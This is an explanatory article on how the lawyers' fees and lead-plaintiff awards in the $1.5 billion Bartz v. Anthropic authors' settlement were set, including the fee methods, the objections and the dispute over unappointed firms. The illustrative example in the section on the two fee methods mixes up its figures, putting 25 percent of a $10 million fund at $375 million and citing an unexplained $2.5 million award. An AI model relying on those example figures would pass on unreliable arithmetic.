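# Lawyers' fees and lead-plaintiff awards in the $1.5 billion Anthropic authors settlement

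## The case, the settlement and how class-action lawyers are paid

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright class action over books that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, downloaded from pirate websites. Three authors filed the suit in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class settlement on record. In a class action, a few named people sue for everyone who has the same claim. The lawyers who run the case are normally paid out of whatever the class recovers, and a judge decides how much they get. The lawyers in this case first asked for $300 million.

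On 20 July 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) awarded the lawyers $101,561,111, just under 6.8 percent of the money. They had by then lowered their request to $187.5 million. She cut the fee because she thought the percentage they wanted would be a windfall, meaning a fee that reflects the size of the fund more than the lawyers' work or risk. She gave each of the three lead plaintiffs (the people or companies who sue on behalf of the class) $15,000 rather than the $50,000 they had sought. Two appeals followed, both from law firms that received nothing, and the parties agree that neither delays the settlement.

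### The lawsuit

Andrea Bartz, a thriller novelist, and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bartz and Johnson also sued through their companies, and the lead plaintiffs in the final order are Graeber and those two companies. Anthropic had copied millions of books from two online pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and kept them in its own central library.

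Judge William Alsup, who had the case until the end of 2025, ruled in June 2025 on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He restated the result that October in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025). Copying the plaintiffs' books in the course of training language models was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but downloading pirated books to build a library was not, at least on the evidence then before him. Because only Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, Alsup had to read every disputed fact in the authors' favor. At trial, the authors would have had to prove those facts to a jury.

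That left the piracy claims for trial. News accounts tend to blur the distinction between piracy and training. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), attributed the payments to Anthropic's use of pirated copies to train Claude, although it also reported Alsup's view that training was lawful. In the settlement agreement, Anthropic represented that the training data for the language models it had released commercially included no part of the two pirate collections.

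In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which turned a suit by three authors into one on behalf of authors and publishers generally. The Copyright Act lets owners claim damages for each work without proving what they lost, from $200 for innocent infringement to $150,000 for willful infringement. Across the 482,460 works covered by the settlement, the ordinary minimum of $750 comes to about $362 million and the maximum to more than $72 billion. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, for permission to appeal the class ruling, and that request was still pending when the two sides signed a term sheet on 25 August 2025. The authors could still have lost class certification, the trial, or an appeal after the trial.

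### What the settlement provides

Anthropic pays $1.5 billion plus interest into a settlement fund in four installments, the last due no later than September 2027, according to Class Counsel's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). "Class counsel" are the lawyers a court appoints to represent everyone in the class. Here the term covers only two firms, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser.

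The fund covers the books on the settlement's Works List. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a timely copyright registration. Anthropic accepted for the purposes of the settlement that every listed book met these criteria, so claimants only had to prove ownership. Each book receives the same amount, about $3,000 before fees and costs, which its author and publisher divide according to their contract or an agreed split. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. In return, class members give up their claims over past downloading and copying, including copying for training. They keep any claims about what Anthropic's models produce and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onward.

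Three further terms directly affect the lawyers' pay. The first is that no money returns to Anthropic. In some settlements the defendant gets back whatever class members fail to claim, so the headline figure overstates what the class receives, and a fee based on it is too generous. Here, leftover money is redistributed to class members where practicable. Any amount the judge cuts from the lawyers' request therefore also stays with the class.

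Class counsel also promised not to ask for more than 25 percent of the fund, or $375 million, but this limit did not entitle them to that sum. Anthropic kept its right to challenge the amount. Defendants often give up that right in what lawyers call a clear-sailing clause. Judges distrust these clauses because a defendant may have agreed not to contest the fees in exchange for a cheaper settlement. Martínez-Olguín noted that this agreement had no such clause.

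### Why a judge has to set the fee

Unlike ordinary clients, most class members could not agree on a fee before the work started or reject a bad offer. The settlement administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members, of whom only the lead plaintiffs had hired lawyers. A judge chose the lawyers for the class. Even if the lead plaintiffs signed a fee agreement, it could not bind the other members.

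The class also cannot count on the defendant to bargain on its behalf, because a company that has agreed on a total usually has no reason to care how the lawyers and the class divide it. Anthropic was something of an exception. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the company and both judges had raised concerns about the size of the first fee request.

That leaves the class members themselves, and few of them have enough at stake to fight. Owners claimed 449,731 works, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), so each percentage point of the $1.5 billion that goes to fees takes about $33 from each claimed work. The reduction from $187.5 million to $101.6 million was worth some $86 million to the class but only about $191 per work. An author who splits the proceeds evenly with a publisher gets about $96 of that, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. For these reasons the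 Ninth Circuit treats a judge at the fee stage as a fiduciary for the class, who must protect its money because its own lawyers now have an interest in taking more of it.

In the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the loser of a lawsuit to pay the winner's lawyers, but a settlement has no loser, and under this one the fees come from the fund. The court's authority to take fees from people who never agreed to pay them comes from the common-fund principle. If one person's lawsuit creates or rescues a pool of money that belongs to many, it would be unfair for the others to take their shares and leave that person with the whole legal bill, so the court spreads the cost across the pool. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in the 1880s in *Trustees v. Greenough*, in which a bondholder had sued to protect a trust fund from waste.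 In *Boeing v. Van Gemert* (1980) it applied the principle to a class action and held that the lawyers' fee could come out of the entire fund, including shares that class members had not yet claimed.

Rule 23(h) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the lawyers to file a motion for their fees and class members to receive notice of it. Any class member may object, as may a party that would have to pay. The judge may hold a hearing and must set out factual findings and legal conclusions, which an appeals court can then review. The Ninth Circuit also requires that class members be able to see the fee motion before their deadline to object. In this case they had about two months, from early December 2025 to 9 February 2026.

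The rule permits only a "reasonable" fee but does not define the word. Judges mainly use two methods to calculate a reasonable fee.

### The two methods, in a small example

Suppose that lawyers win a $10 million settlement for 1,000 people with equal claims, after working 2,000 hours at $500 an hour.

Under the percentage method, the judge awards the lawyers a share of the settlement fund. The Ninth Circuit usually starts at 25 percent, which would be $375 million of the $1.5 billion fund.

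The alternative is to multiply the lawyers' reasonable hours by reasonable hourly rates. The result is called the lodestar, which in the example is 2,000 hours × $500, or $1 million. The judge can then raise or lower it with a multiplier. Class-action lawyers typically work on contingency, so they earn nothing if they lose, and being paid only their normal rates when they win would not compensate them for the cases they lost. A multiplier above 1 makes up for that risk and can also reward good work or a good result. With a multiplier of 1.5, the lawyers in the example would receive $1.5 million.

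Any fee has both a percentage and a multiplier, whichever way the judge arrived at it:

multiplier = fee ÷ lodestar = (percentage × fund) ÷ (hours × rate)

The $2.5 million award therefore implies a multiplier of 2.5, and the $1.5 million award is 15 percent of the fund. A judge who has used one method can test the result against the other, which lawyers call a cross-check.

The formula also shows why large settlements cause trouble. If the same 2,000 hours had produced $100 million instead of $10 million, a 25 percent fee would be $25 million. The multiplier would be 25, and the lawyers would have earned $12,500 an hour. Bigger cases usually take more hours, but the hours don't necessarily grow in proportion to the fund, which can be large mainly because the class is large.

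A service award is a payment to a lead plaintiff for work and risk on behalf of the class, on top of that plaintiff's share of the settlement. If the example had two lead plaintiffs and the judge gave each of them $5,000, that $10,000 would come out of the fund along with the $2.5 million fee, leaving $7.49 million before expenses. An ordinary class member would receive $7,490 and a lead plaintiff $12,490.

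### Timeline

- 25 September 2025: Alsup granted preliminary approval, the provisional finding that allows notice to go out to the class. He called the settlement "fair" from the bench, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) recorded, and warned that the claims process could be complicated.
- 4 December 2025: Class counsel filed their first fee request, for 20 percent of the fund, or $300 million, as reported in the Daily Journal's *Class counsel request 20% fee in historic $1.5B Anthropic deal* (2025).
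- 23 December 2025: Days before he took inactive status, Alsup issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025). He objected to the size of the request and to any payment for three law firms that he had never appointed, and left the decision to his successor.
- January 2026: The court reassigned the case at random to Martínez-Olguín, a change that Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) announced on 12 January.
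- 19 March 2026: Class counsel moved for final approval and cut the fee request to $187.5 million.
- 14 May 2026: Martínez-Olguín heard the motions. She held back approval and asked for more detail on the fee and the service awards.
- 20 July 2026: She approved the settlement, the reduced fee and the reduced awards. Owners had by then claimed more than 91 percent of the works on the list.
- August 2026: Three firms that she had left out of the fee award filed two notices of appeal. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak filed theirs together just before the deadline of 19 August, and Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard filed the other.

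No class member appealed in time. It was unclear at first whether the appeal by Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak covered more than fees. Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, pointed out that the firms said they would focus on fees but had worded their notice as an appeal from the whole judgment. This mattered to authors waiting for money because, under the agreement, an appeal about fees alone does not postpone the settlement, while a broader one does. On 2 September Class Counsel told the court that both appeals concerned only the fee award and that the parties agreed the settlement had taken effect. In November the settlement administrator said on its website for claimants, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, that the first payments, about 70 percent of what each work is due, were expected in the week of 23 November.

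## The request, the objections and the judge's questions on 14 May 2026

When Martínez-Olguín heard the case on 14 May 2026, class counsel had made four requests for money. They asked for 12.5 percent of the settlement fund in fees, or $187.5 million, and $2,975,197 for expenses they had already paid. They also asked for a reserve of $18.22 million for future expenses and a service award of $50,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs. Together the requests came to about $208.8 million, or 13.9 percent of the $1.5 billion. The fee would have been slightly more than $187.5 million because class counsel wanted a percentage of the whole fund, including the interest it earns.

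The expenses included experts, discovery, mediation and legal research. Class counsel did not charge the class for hotels, meals or the two law professors whose opinions they filed to support the fee. About $15 million of the reserve was for JND Legal Administration, the company that runs the claims process.

### From $300 million to $187.5 million

In December 2025, class counsel requested $300 million, with $225 million for themselves and $75 million for three non-appointed firms. In his memorandum of 23 December, Alsup ordered every firm that wanted money to file a declaration about its fee agreements. A week later, each firm declared that it had no agreement to share fees with any party or absent class member.

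Class counsel lowered their request by $112.5 million on 19 March 2026. Rachel Geman of Lieff Cabraser and Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey wrote in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (Geman and Nelson, 2026) that they were doing this to allay the court's concerns. Of the reduction, $75 million was the money for the other firms. The remaining $37.5 million came from class counsel's own share, which fell from 15 percent of the fund to 12.5 percent.

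Some press reports of the hearing got this history wrong. The Next Web's *Federal judge holds back on Anthropic's $1.5bn author settlement* (2026) said the request had fallen from 15 percent to 12.5 percent, which is correct for class counsel's own share but not for the request as a whole. Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* missed the reduction and gave the fee request as about $300 million, with nearly $2 million in expenses and a $17 million reserve. Those were the December figures, which Graphic Policy's *The Lawyers Behind the $1.5 Billion Anthropic Settlement Slash their Fee Bid* (2026) had set out in March when it reported the cut. With the service awards, they add up to the total of about $320 million that was still being reported in May, when it was some $110 million too high.

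| Request | December 2025 | At the hearing, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | $300 million (20%) | $187.5 million (12.5%) |
| Expenses | about $1.97 million | $2,975,197 |
| Cost reserve | about $17 million | $18.22 million |
| Service awards | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | about $319 million | about $208.8 million |

### The class members who objected to the fee

When the objection deadline passed on 9 February 2026, class counsel were still asking for 20 percent, and the notice to class members allowed for up to 25 percent. The July order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists eight fee-related objections, under the names Golomski, Werner, Sappington, Bond, Story, Sills, Smith and Miles.

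Sappington wanted the fee cut by 98.8 percent, arguing that the settlement was 98.8 percent below a maximum penalty of $250,000 per work. The maximum is $150,000. Sappington also assumed that class counsel had asked for the full 25 percent, or $375 million. Applied to that amount, the formula would have left the lawyers $4.5 million, about a sixth of what their time was worth at their normal rates. Geman and Nelson replied that Sappington had ignored the risk of losing at trial, of a jury awarding less than $3,100 per work, and of losing a good verdict afterwards. They were right that the statutory maximum is a poor measure, since the class had little prospect of collecting it. But Sappington's idea of tying the fee to what the class recovered was sounder than the arithmetic, because the Ninth Circuit treats the benefit to the class as the most important factor in a fee.

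Story's objection came closest to the judge's eventual reasoning. According to class counsel's brief, Story called the fee "disconnected from actual workload requirements" and thought the implied hourly rates were too high. A fee of $187.5 million works out to about $5,450 for each of the 34,382 hours that class counsel had worked or expected to work, while their billing rates ran from $550 to $2,250. Class counsel answered that the Ninth Circuit endorses the percentage method because it gives lawyers a reason to seek a larger recovery, which is a reason to use a percentage but doesn't justify 12.5 percent in particular.

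Sills, like Sappington, objected to a 25 percent fee. Class counsel pointed out that they were asking for half of that, which was true on 19 March but not in February, when objections were due.

Three objections dealt partly or wholly with expenses:

- Golomski challenged the size of the reserve. Class counsel replied that the administrator's $15 million budget accounted for most of it.
- Werner, a lawyer and the author of seven books, argued that class counsel should receive less because the settlement papers did not explain how to file documents with the court electronically. Class counsel said this had nothing to do with their expenses.
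- Smith thought they should forfeit their expenses if the Works List contained any errors. They called the suggestion legally unsupported.

The other two supported the settlement. Heidi Bond, a former clerk to Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, worried about when the lawyers would be paid and about Anthropic's financial prospects. Miles asked the judge to approve the settlement but reduce the fee to 15 percent. Class counsel said that objection was moot because they had reduced their request to 12.5 percent.

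### How much the small number of objections counts

Class counsel argued that the small number of objections supported the fee. They said the class included universities, bestselling authors and large publishers, which have the means and motive to oppose a fee they find excessive. They relied on *In re Remeron*, a 2005 decision in which a federal judge in New Jersey drew the same inference about a class of sophisticated businesses. A California judge may find the reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

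The argument has some force for the biggest publishers. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the Works List, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If it splits the proceeds evenly with its authors, each percentage point of the fund that goes to fees costs Bloomsbury roughly $235,000. That is enough to justify paying a lawyer to write an objection, but no publisher appears in the July order's list of fee objections.

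It is much weaker for the rest of the class. By mid-March the administrator had received roughly 99,000 claims, including 90,476 from authors and 2,379 from publishers, and a typical author had too little at stake to fight. The publishers' silence is also harder to interpret than class counsel suggested. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, the firms class counsel brought in to work with publishers, stood to share in the December request, so publishers who relied on them for advice had no disinterested adviser on the fee.

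The count of objections was not entirely reliable either. Class counsel's brief puts the number of class members who challenged the fee at seven in one place and eight in another. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later noted that class counsel had known of some objections to the settlement and chosen not to put them on the record. The clerk had also sealed many of the objections without a formal request from the people who filed them. Martínez-Olguín ordered a long list of them unsealed on 8 April. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) found that at least six were still sealed on 20 April, including Sills's objection to the fee.

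Lea Bishop, a professor who was not a class member, also complained about disclosure. Bishop (2026) pointed out in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval* that the motion never mentioned Alsup's December order on fees. Class counsel discussed that order in a separate fee brief filed the same day as the motion. The judge struck all objections from people outside the class.

The small number of objections does not seem to have helped the lawyers much. Martínez-Olguín counted the class's favorable reaction as a reason to approve the settlement, but she did not mention it among her reasons for the fee, which she cut by nearly half.

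The judge overruled the fee objections as a group, first because she had already reduced the award. She added that the objectors did not appreciate the economics of class actions or the risk the lawyers had taken, and that they mainly complained that the class should have received more money, without explaining convincingly why $1.5 billion was too little. Apart from the first reason, almost all of this comes nearly word for word from the draft that class counsel had written for her. This reasoning fairly answers Sappington's objection but hardly answers Story's, which was about the lawyers' pay for the work they did. The judge overruled Story's objection even though she had by then accepted much of its substance.

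### The hearing

The court streamed the hearing online. Seven objectors spoke for two minutes each, and James Bartolomei, a lawyer for several others, had five minutes, according to *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026) is the fullest account, and in its summary none of the seven talked about fees. Werner, the only one who had objected to the fee in writing, spoke about independent authors and about publishers who had failed to register copyrights. Victoria Pinder complained that four of her books shared one registration and so would earn a single payment. Others raised pseudonyms, the gap between $3,000 and the $150,000 maximum, and Anthropic's continuing profits from the books. Bartolomei wanted class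 members to have another 35 days to decide whether to opt out, because the settlement website had never posted Alsup's fair use ruling.

Nelson told the judge that owners had claimed 92.77 percent of the works and that the payment would be about $3,100 per work. That is roughly the whole fund divided by the number of works on the list, before deductions. If the judge had granted everything the lawyers asked for, about $2,885 would have been left for each claimed work, not counting interest.

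Most of her own questions were about the lawyers' requests. She asked counsel for the three best Ninth Circuit cases supporting a fee of that size. Counsel reported that their work so far was worth about $22 million and that they expected the total to reach $27 million. The requested fee was 6.92 times the larger figure, or about 8.5 times the smaller one. Counsel defended it by citing the result, the high claims rate, and their work in uncovering the piracy, building the Works List and litigating in an untested area of law.

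Neither Authors Alliance nor the press reports named the three cases. Only one case, *In re College Athlete NIL Litigation* (2025), can be tied to the hearing with confidence, because the July order mentions what counsel said about it. In that case, another judge of the same court had awarded 20 percent of a $1.976 billion fund without checking the fee against the lawyers' hours. Geman and Nelson had called it perhaps the closest comparison. At the hearing, class counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier there had been 3.3 or 3.4, about half of what they were seeking, so the case supported their percentage better than their multiplier.

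Her question may have been hard to answer because the March brief's examples of multipliers above 6.92 all came from federal courts in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. The highest multiplier it cited from within the Ninth Circuit was 5.5, which Alsup had awarded to Lieff Cabraser in a case against Wells Fargo.

She pressed counsel on why they needed a cost reserve when they could pay the costs first and then ask for reimbursement. Authors Alliance took her to be skeptical about money spent outside the court's view. Counsel referred her to the itemized costs in their March declaration and said that most of the money would go to running the claims process, under a $15 million cap, and that anything unspent would return to the class.

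She also questioned why the lead plaintiffs should receive $50,000 each. Counsel cited the visibility of the case, the work the three had done and the lack of objections to the awards.

### What she asked for afterwards

News reports presented these questions as an obstacle to the settlement. Brittain (2026), in *US judge considers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of authors' lawsuit* for Reuters, wrote that the judge did not grant final approval and wanted more detail on issues including the fees and the payments to lead plaintiffs. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's historic 1.5bn deal with authors faces questions from US judge*, went a little further and reported that the judge would need those details before approving the settlement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, by contrast, described the hearing as almost anticlimactic.

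The judge took the motions under submission, which means that she had heard the arguments and would rule later in writing. Judges often do this, and it does not imply that they are likely to refuse. A short order she signed the same day did not require further evidence or argument about the fee, the reserve or the service awards. The demand for more detail therefore seems to have consisted of her questions in court, most of which counsel answered during the hearing.

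The order also allowed Anthropic to file up to two pages by 21 May on why the judge should not honor late requests to leave the class. Class counsel had to file a revised proposed order by the same date, addressing the substance of the objections and marking the changes. She would accept nothing more from the objectors.

A proposed order is a draft decision that lawyers write for a judge to sign or change. Class counsel filed their first version in March and a revised one on 30 April, two weeks before the hearing. In the marked-up April version, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), they updated the share of works claimed from 54 to 91.3 percent and the number of objections and comments from 41 to 52. They also changed the expenses from $2,779,950 to $2,975,197, which was already the figure in their March brief, and added their answer to Miles. The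 fee stayed at 12.5 percent. Under the draft, the judge would find it unnecessary to check that percentage against the lawyers' hours.

It would also have had her reject several objections on procedural grounds, for example because the authors had sent them to the settlement administrator instead of the court. Her instruction to deal with the substance suggests that she was dissatisfied with this approach, and in July she declined to reject any objection on those grounds.

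The July order cites a second supplemental proposed order, most likely the one due on 21 May, in which class counsel reported four more late requests to leave the class, for a total of nine. A tenth arrived on 30 June, nearly five months after the deadline, from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills. The settlement administrator responded with a declaration that she had mailed him three notices. Martínez-Olguín eventually allowed two of the ten requests, those of the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells.

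None of this seems to have affected the fee. Every filing by class counsel that she cites in her fee analysis dates from March or earlier, and the only later material is what they told her at the hearing about the college athletes' case. She kept much of their draft's discussion of the settlement and the objections, but wrote a different analysis of the fee.

She also corrected a smaller point in the draft. Class counsel had written that one objector, Larson, supported the service awards, and had quoted Larson as saying that lead plaintiffs should be entitled to $50,000. Martínez-Olguín wrote that Larson supported the awards "in part" and quoted the rest of the sentence, in which Larson pointed out that other class members would get only $3,000.

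## Deciding which law firms may be paid

Before deciding how much the lawyers should earn, a judge has to decide which lawyers the fund should pay. The first fee request was for $300 million, including $75 million for three firms that no judge had appointed. They were Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, a small copyright firm, and Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, which worked with publishers. The three firms' share came to roughly $170 for each claimed work. Alsup thought they should get nothing. Martínez-Olguín agreed, and all three firms have appealed.

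### Appointment, and when other lawyers can be paid

Rule 23(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge who certifies a class to appoint lawyers for it. The judge must consider the work the lawyers have already done on the claims, their experience with similar cases, their knowledge of the law and the resources they will commit. The judge may also ask them to propose fee terms and may include such terms in the appointment order. Once appointed, the lawyers owe their duty to the whole class, not only to the lead plaintiffs who hired them.

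Class members can't vet their lawyers themselves, as an ordinary client would. Vetting the appointed lawyers would achieve little if those lawyers could then bring in other firms and promise them part of the fund.

Rule 23(h), which governs fees, does not limit payment to appointed lawyers. The rule's official 2003 note gives two examples of others who might be paid if their work benefited the class: lawyers who acted for the class before certification, and lawyers for objectors. This follows from the common-fund principle that a lawyer who has enlarged the fund has some claim on it, whether or not the court appointed that lawyer.

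In *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees*, class counsel relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in the Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" litigation, over cars that cheated on emissions tests. The court wrote that "even non-class counsel can be entitled to attorneys' fees." But it upheld the trial judge's refusal to pay lawyers who had represented individual car owners, because they had not shown that their work benefited the class. The trial judge had also set rules at the start for any firm that hoped to be paid for common work, including a requirement to get authorization from the lead lawyers. The three firms in the Anthropic case were better placed in one respect, because class counsel had asked them to do the work. But Alsup had set no such rules, and he had never agreed to pay them.

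Class counsel also cited *Arkin v. Pressman* (2022), an Eleventh Circuit decision that does not bind a California judge. Under *Arkin*, lawyers who were not appointed are generally entitled to a share if they give the class a "substantial and independent benefit" that helps to create or improve the fund. The independence requirement is a problem for firms that worked at class counsel's request. If they only did what class counsel would otherwise have done, they saved class counsel labor but did not necessarily add to the fund.

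### How the three firms entered the case

The authors originally proposed classes that left publishers out. At the certification hearing, Alsup asked what would happen where an author had assigned all the relevant rights to a publisher, and in July 2025 he certified a single class that included both authors and publishers. He appointed Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser to represent it. Their motion had also named Cowan DeBaets as additional class counsel, in a footnote and a signature block, but he did not appoint that firm.

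Class counsel's main explanation for bringing in Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak is that publishers were added to the case. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which the two sides filed in January to brief the new judge, says class counsel invited the two firms to represent the publishers' interests. The Association of American Publishers, the largest publishing trade group in the United States, supported the arrangement. Class counsel filed a notice that the firms had joined the case as "Publishers' Coordination Counsel," and the court allowed their lawyers to appear.

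That permission lets a lawyer from outside California take part in a case but does not make the lawyer a representative of the class. In his December memorandum for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup wrote that a firm could not appoint itself class counsel "by showing up," and that class counsel could not appoint someone else to do their work.

Class counsel tried again when they presented the settlement in September 2025. Their draft notice to class members listed six firms under the heading "The Lawyers Representing You": the two appointed firms, the three others, and Fairmark Partners, for which the later fee request disclosed no payment. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak had also signed the settlement agreement, though Alsup did not notice this at the time.

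At a hearing on 8 September, Judge Alsup told the lawyers that "not one penny" would go to anyone except class counsel. Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey asked to raise the matter again later. Alsup softened a little, saying the answer was no for now and "probably never" in the future, and that the other lawyers were proceeding at their own risk. The next draft of the notice named only class counsel.

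The firms therefore had clear warning about anything they did after 8 September. Some of the work they wanted to be paid for, including their part in the August mediation, came before that date, but even then they knew or could have known that Alsup had appointed only two firms.

Later that month Alsup asked in writing whether anyone was paying a law firm for work on the case or expected to do so. Class counsel answered no, except for what the court might award through a fee petition, and said the same applied to the firms working with authors and publishers. In December Alsup complained, correctly, that this answer had not mentioned any plan to divide the fee by percentages, or to pay the other firms a higher multiple of their billings than class counsel would receive. He already knew that the firms hoped to be paid from the fund, but he did not learn until December how much they wanted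 and how they had agreed to divide it.

### What the firms say they did

Class counsel make the strongest case for Cowan DeBaets. The firm helped the authors respond to Anthropic's demands for evidence and advised on fair use and copyright ownership, the two issues on which the lawsuit was most likely to fail. It later helped with the Works List, particularly for older books, and with the plan for dividing the money. The firm did much of this work before Alsup had appointed any counsel.

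Alsup thought that Cowan DeBaets had not appeared in the case until the day before the first settlement hearing in September 2025. Class counsel replied that he was mistaken, because the court had granted an application by Scott Sholder, a partner at the firm, on 16 September 2024, less than a month after the authors sued. If class counsel are right, Cowan DeBaets fits one of the examples in the note to Rule 23(h) fairly well, and neither of the publishers' firms does.

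Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak joined about a month before the settlement. Class counsel credit them with these contributions:

- They worked with publishers on the Works List, and found and prepared two outside witnesses for the trial.
- They took part in the mediation, where class counsel valued their experience with large settlements and the publishers' bargaining power.
- They held six online or in-person town halls for about 800 representatives of publishers.
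- They persuaded publishers to supply contact details for more than 750,000 authors and other possible owners.

The contact details are probably the most persuasive item. They covered nearly 320,000 works, about two-thirds of the list, and class members have to be found before they can be paid. But the class may not have needed two more law firms to get the details, because publishers were class members themselves and stood to collect hundreds of millions of dollars.

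Anthropic signed the joint statement but declined, in a footnote, to endorse anything in it about these firms. It said it had dealt with them only to a limited extent in settlement talks and hardly at all otherwise. Anthropic did not deny the account of the firms' work, but that account comes only from the firms themselves and from class counsel, who had agreed to share the fee with them.

Anthropic had already opposed the $75 million payment in December. *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says* (Lidgett, 2025) reported that the company saw "scant justification" for it. *Anthropic objects to attorneys' fees for Non-Class Counsel* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) described the payment as the main dispute in Anthropic's filing, ahead of its suggestion that the judge pay class counsel based on their hours. Class counsel answered that Anthropic wanted to discourage good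 firms from suing it again, which may be true but doesn't affect whether these three firms had earned the money.

### One multiplier that hid four others

The December request described the $300 million as a 20 percent fee "to Class Counsel" at a multiplier of 9.32. Alsup had to read the attached declarations and do the arithmetic himself to find that the request contained several very different multipliers.

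| Recipient | Amount requested | Share of the fund | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, as presented | $300 million | 20% | 9.32 |
| Class counsel | $225 million | 15% | about 8 |
| Three non-appointed firms | $75 million | 5% | about 11, 14 and 96 |

Alsup did not match the last three figures to particular firms. At a multiplier of 96, a lawyer who normally bills $1,000 an hour would receive $96,000 for each hour of work.

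A combined multiplier can hide a figure like that because it is an average weighted by each firm's billings. Suppose one firm does $10 million of work and receives $30 million, a multiplier of 3, while a second does $100,000 of work and receives $5 million, a multiplier of 50. Together they receive $35 million for $10.1 million of work, and a judge who saw only the combined multiplier of about 3.5 would have no reason to look at the second firm.

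The same thing happened here on a larger scale. A $300 million fee and a multiplier of 9.32 imply a lodestar of about $32.2 million. Class counsel's own lodestar, including expected future work, was $27.1 million. If most of the remaining $5.1 million was the three firms' time, they would have received an average of nearly 15 times their normal rates under the request.

The differences arose because the firms had agreed to divide the fee by fixed percentages rather than in proportion to their work. Plaintiffs' lawyers often make such agreements, and a firm with rare expertise may be worth more than its share of the hours. But the usual reason for a high multiplier is the risk of earning nothing, and class counsel took more of that risk than the publishers' firms did. Class counsel took on the case in 2024, when no court had ruled on any of the main issues. The publishers' firms joined after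 Alsup had allowed the piracy claims to go to trial and certified the class. Whichever multipliers belonged to the publishers' firms, both were higher than class counsel's.

Class counsel's expert on multipliers did not defend the higher multipliers either. In *Declaration of Prof. William B. Rubenstein*, Rubenstein (2025) used "Class Counsel" to mean the two appointed firms, and class counsel later confirmed that he had addressed only those two firms' fees.

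The declarations also disclosed payments that the request had not mentioned. Class counsel intended to give $137,431.40 to two more firms, Archstone Law Group and Slarskey, for work they did while retained by the Textbook and Academic Authors Association. A judge can avoid searching for such details by requiring a single table of every recipient's lodestar, requested fee and multiplier, together with any agreement to share the money.

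### Alsup's other objections

In an 11-page memorandum, Alsup opposed paying the three firms anything, even out of class counsel's own award. He presented most of the memorandum as advice to his successor. He had four main concerns besides the multipliers.

He objected that the notice told class members about the two appointed firms and the fee those firms might seek, but not that other lawyers would ask for another $75 million. But the notice had warned of fees of up to 25 percent, or $375 million, and the whole request was for less. Class members therefore knew how much they might lose to lawyers but not which lawyers would get it, and an author might well have objected to paying the publishers' lawyers without objecting to the total.

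Alsup also thought that class counsel could and should have done most of the work themselves. Because he had never considered appointing the other firms, he could not check them for conflicts of interest, prevent them from duplicating work, or judge whether they would add anything. Class counsel reply that lawyers commonly bring in other firms and that these ones did useful things. That answers the charge that the work was worthless, but doesn't explain why class counsel shouldn't have done it themselves. Alsup also asked whether, if unapproved firms had done so much, the appointed ones had done their work properly and deserved $225 million for it.

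His third concern was equal treatment. Publishers who wanted their own lawyers would normally pay for them. If the fund paid instead, those publishers would benefit at the expense of everyone else in the class. This seems to be his best argument against paying Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak. Authors and publishers were competing for shares of the same $3,000 per book, and under the December request authors would have helped pay lawyers who were representing the publishers' interests. The firms can reply that some of their work, such as collecting addresses, helped authors too. But that work is hard to separate from the work they did for publishers, and the request did not list separate fees for the two.

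The last concern, that fees might have been used to buy support for the settlement, was the most serious and had the least evidence. Anthropic could cancel the settlement if too many class members opted out, and a few large publishers with thousands of titles each could have affected whether that happened. Alsup saw a "genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the firms far more than their normal rates for using their influence with publishers and authors to support the settlement. He also worried that the publishers' firms might pass some of their fee back to publishers as a reward for staying in. He did not find that either had happened. Owners of only 1,802 works opted out in time, but few opt-outs would be expected whether the settlement was attractive or support for it had been bought.

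### The declarations and the suggested investigation

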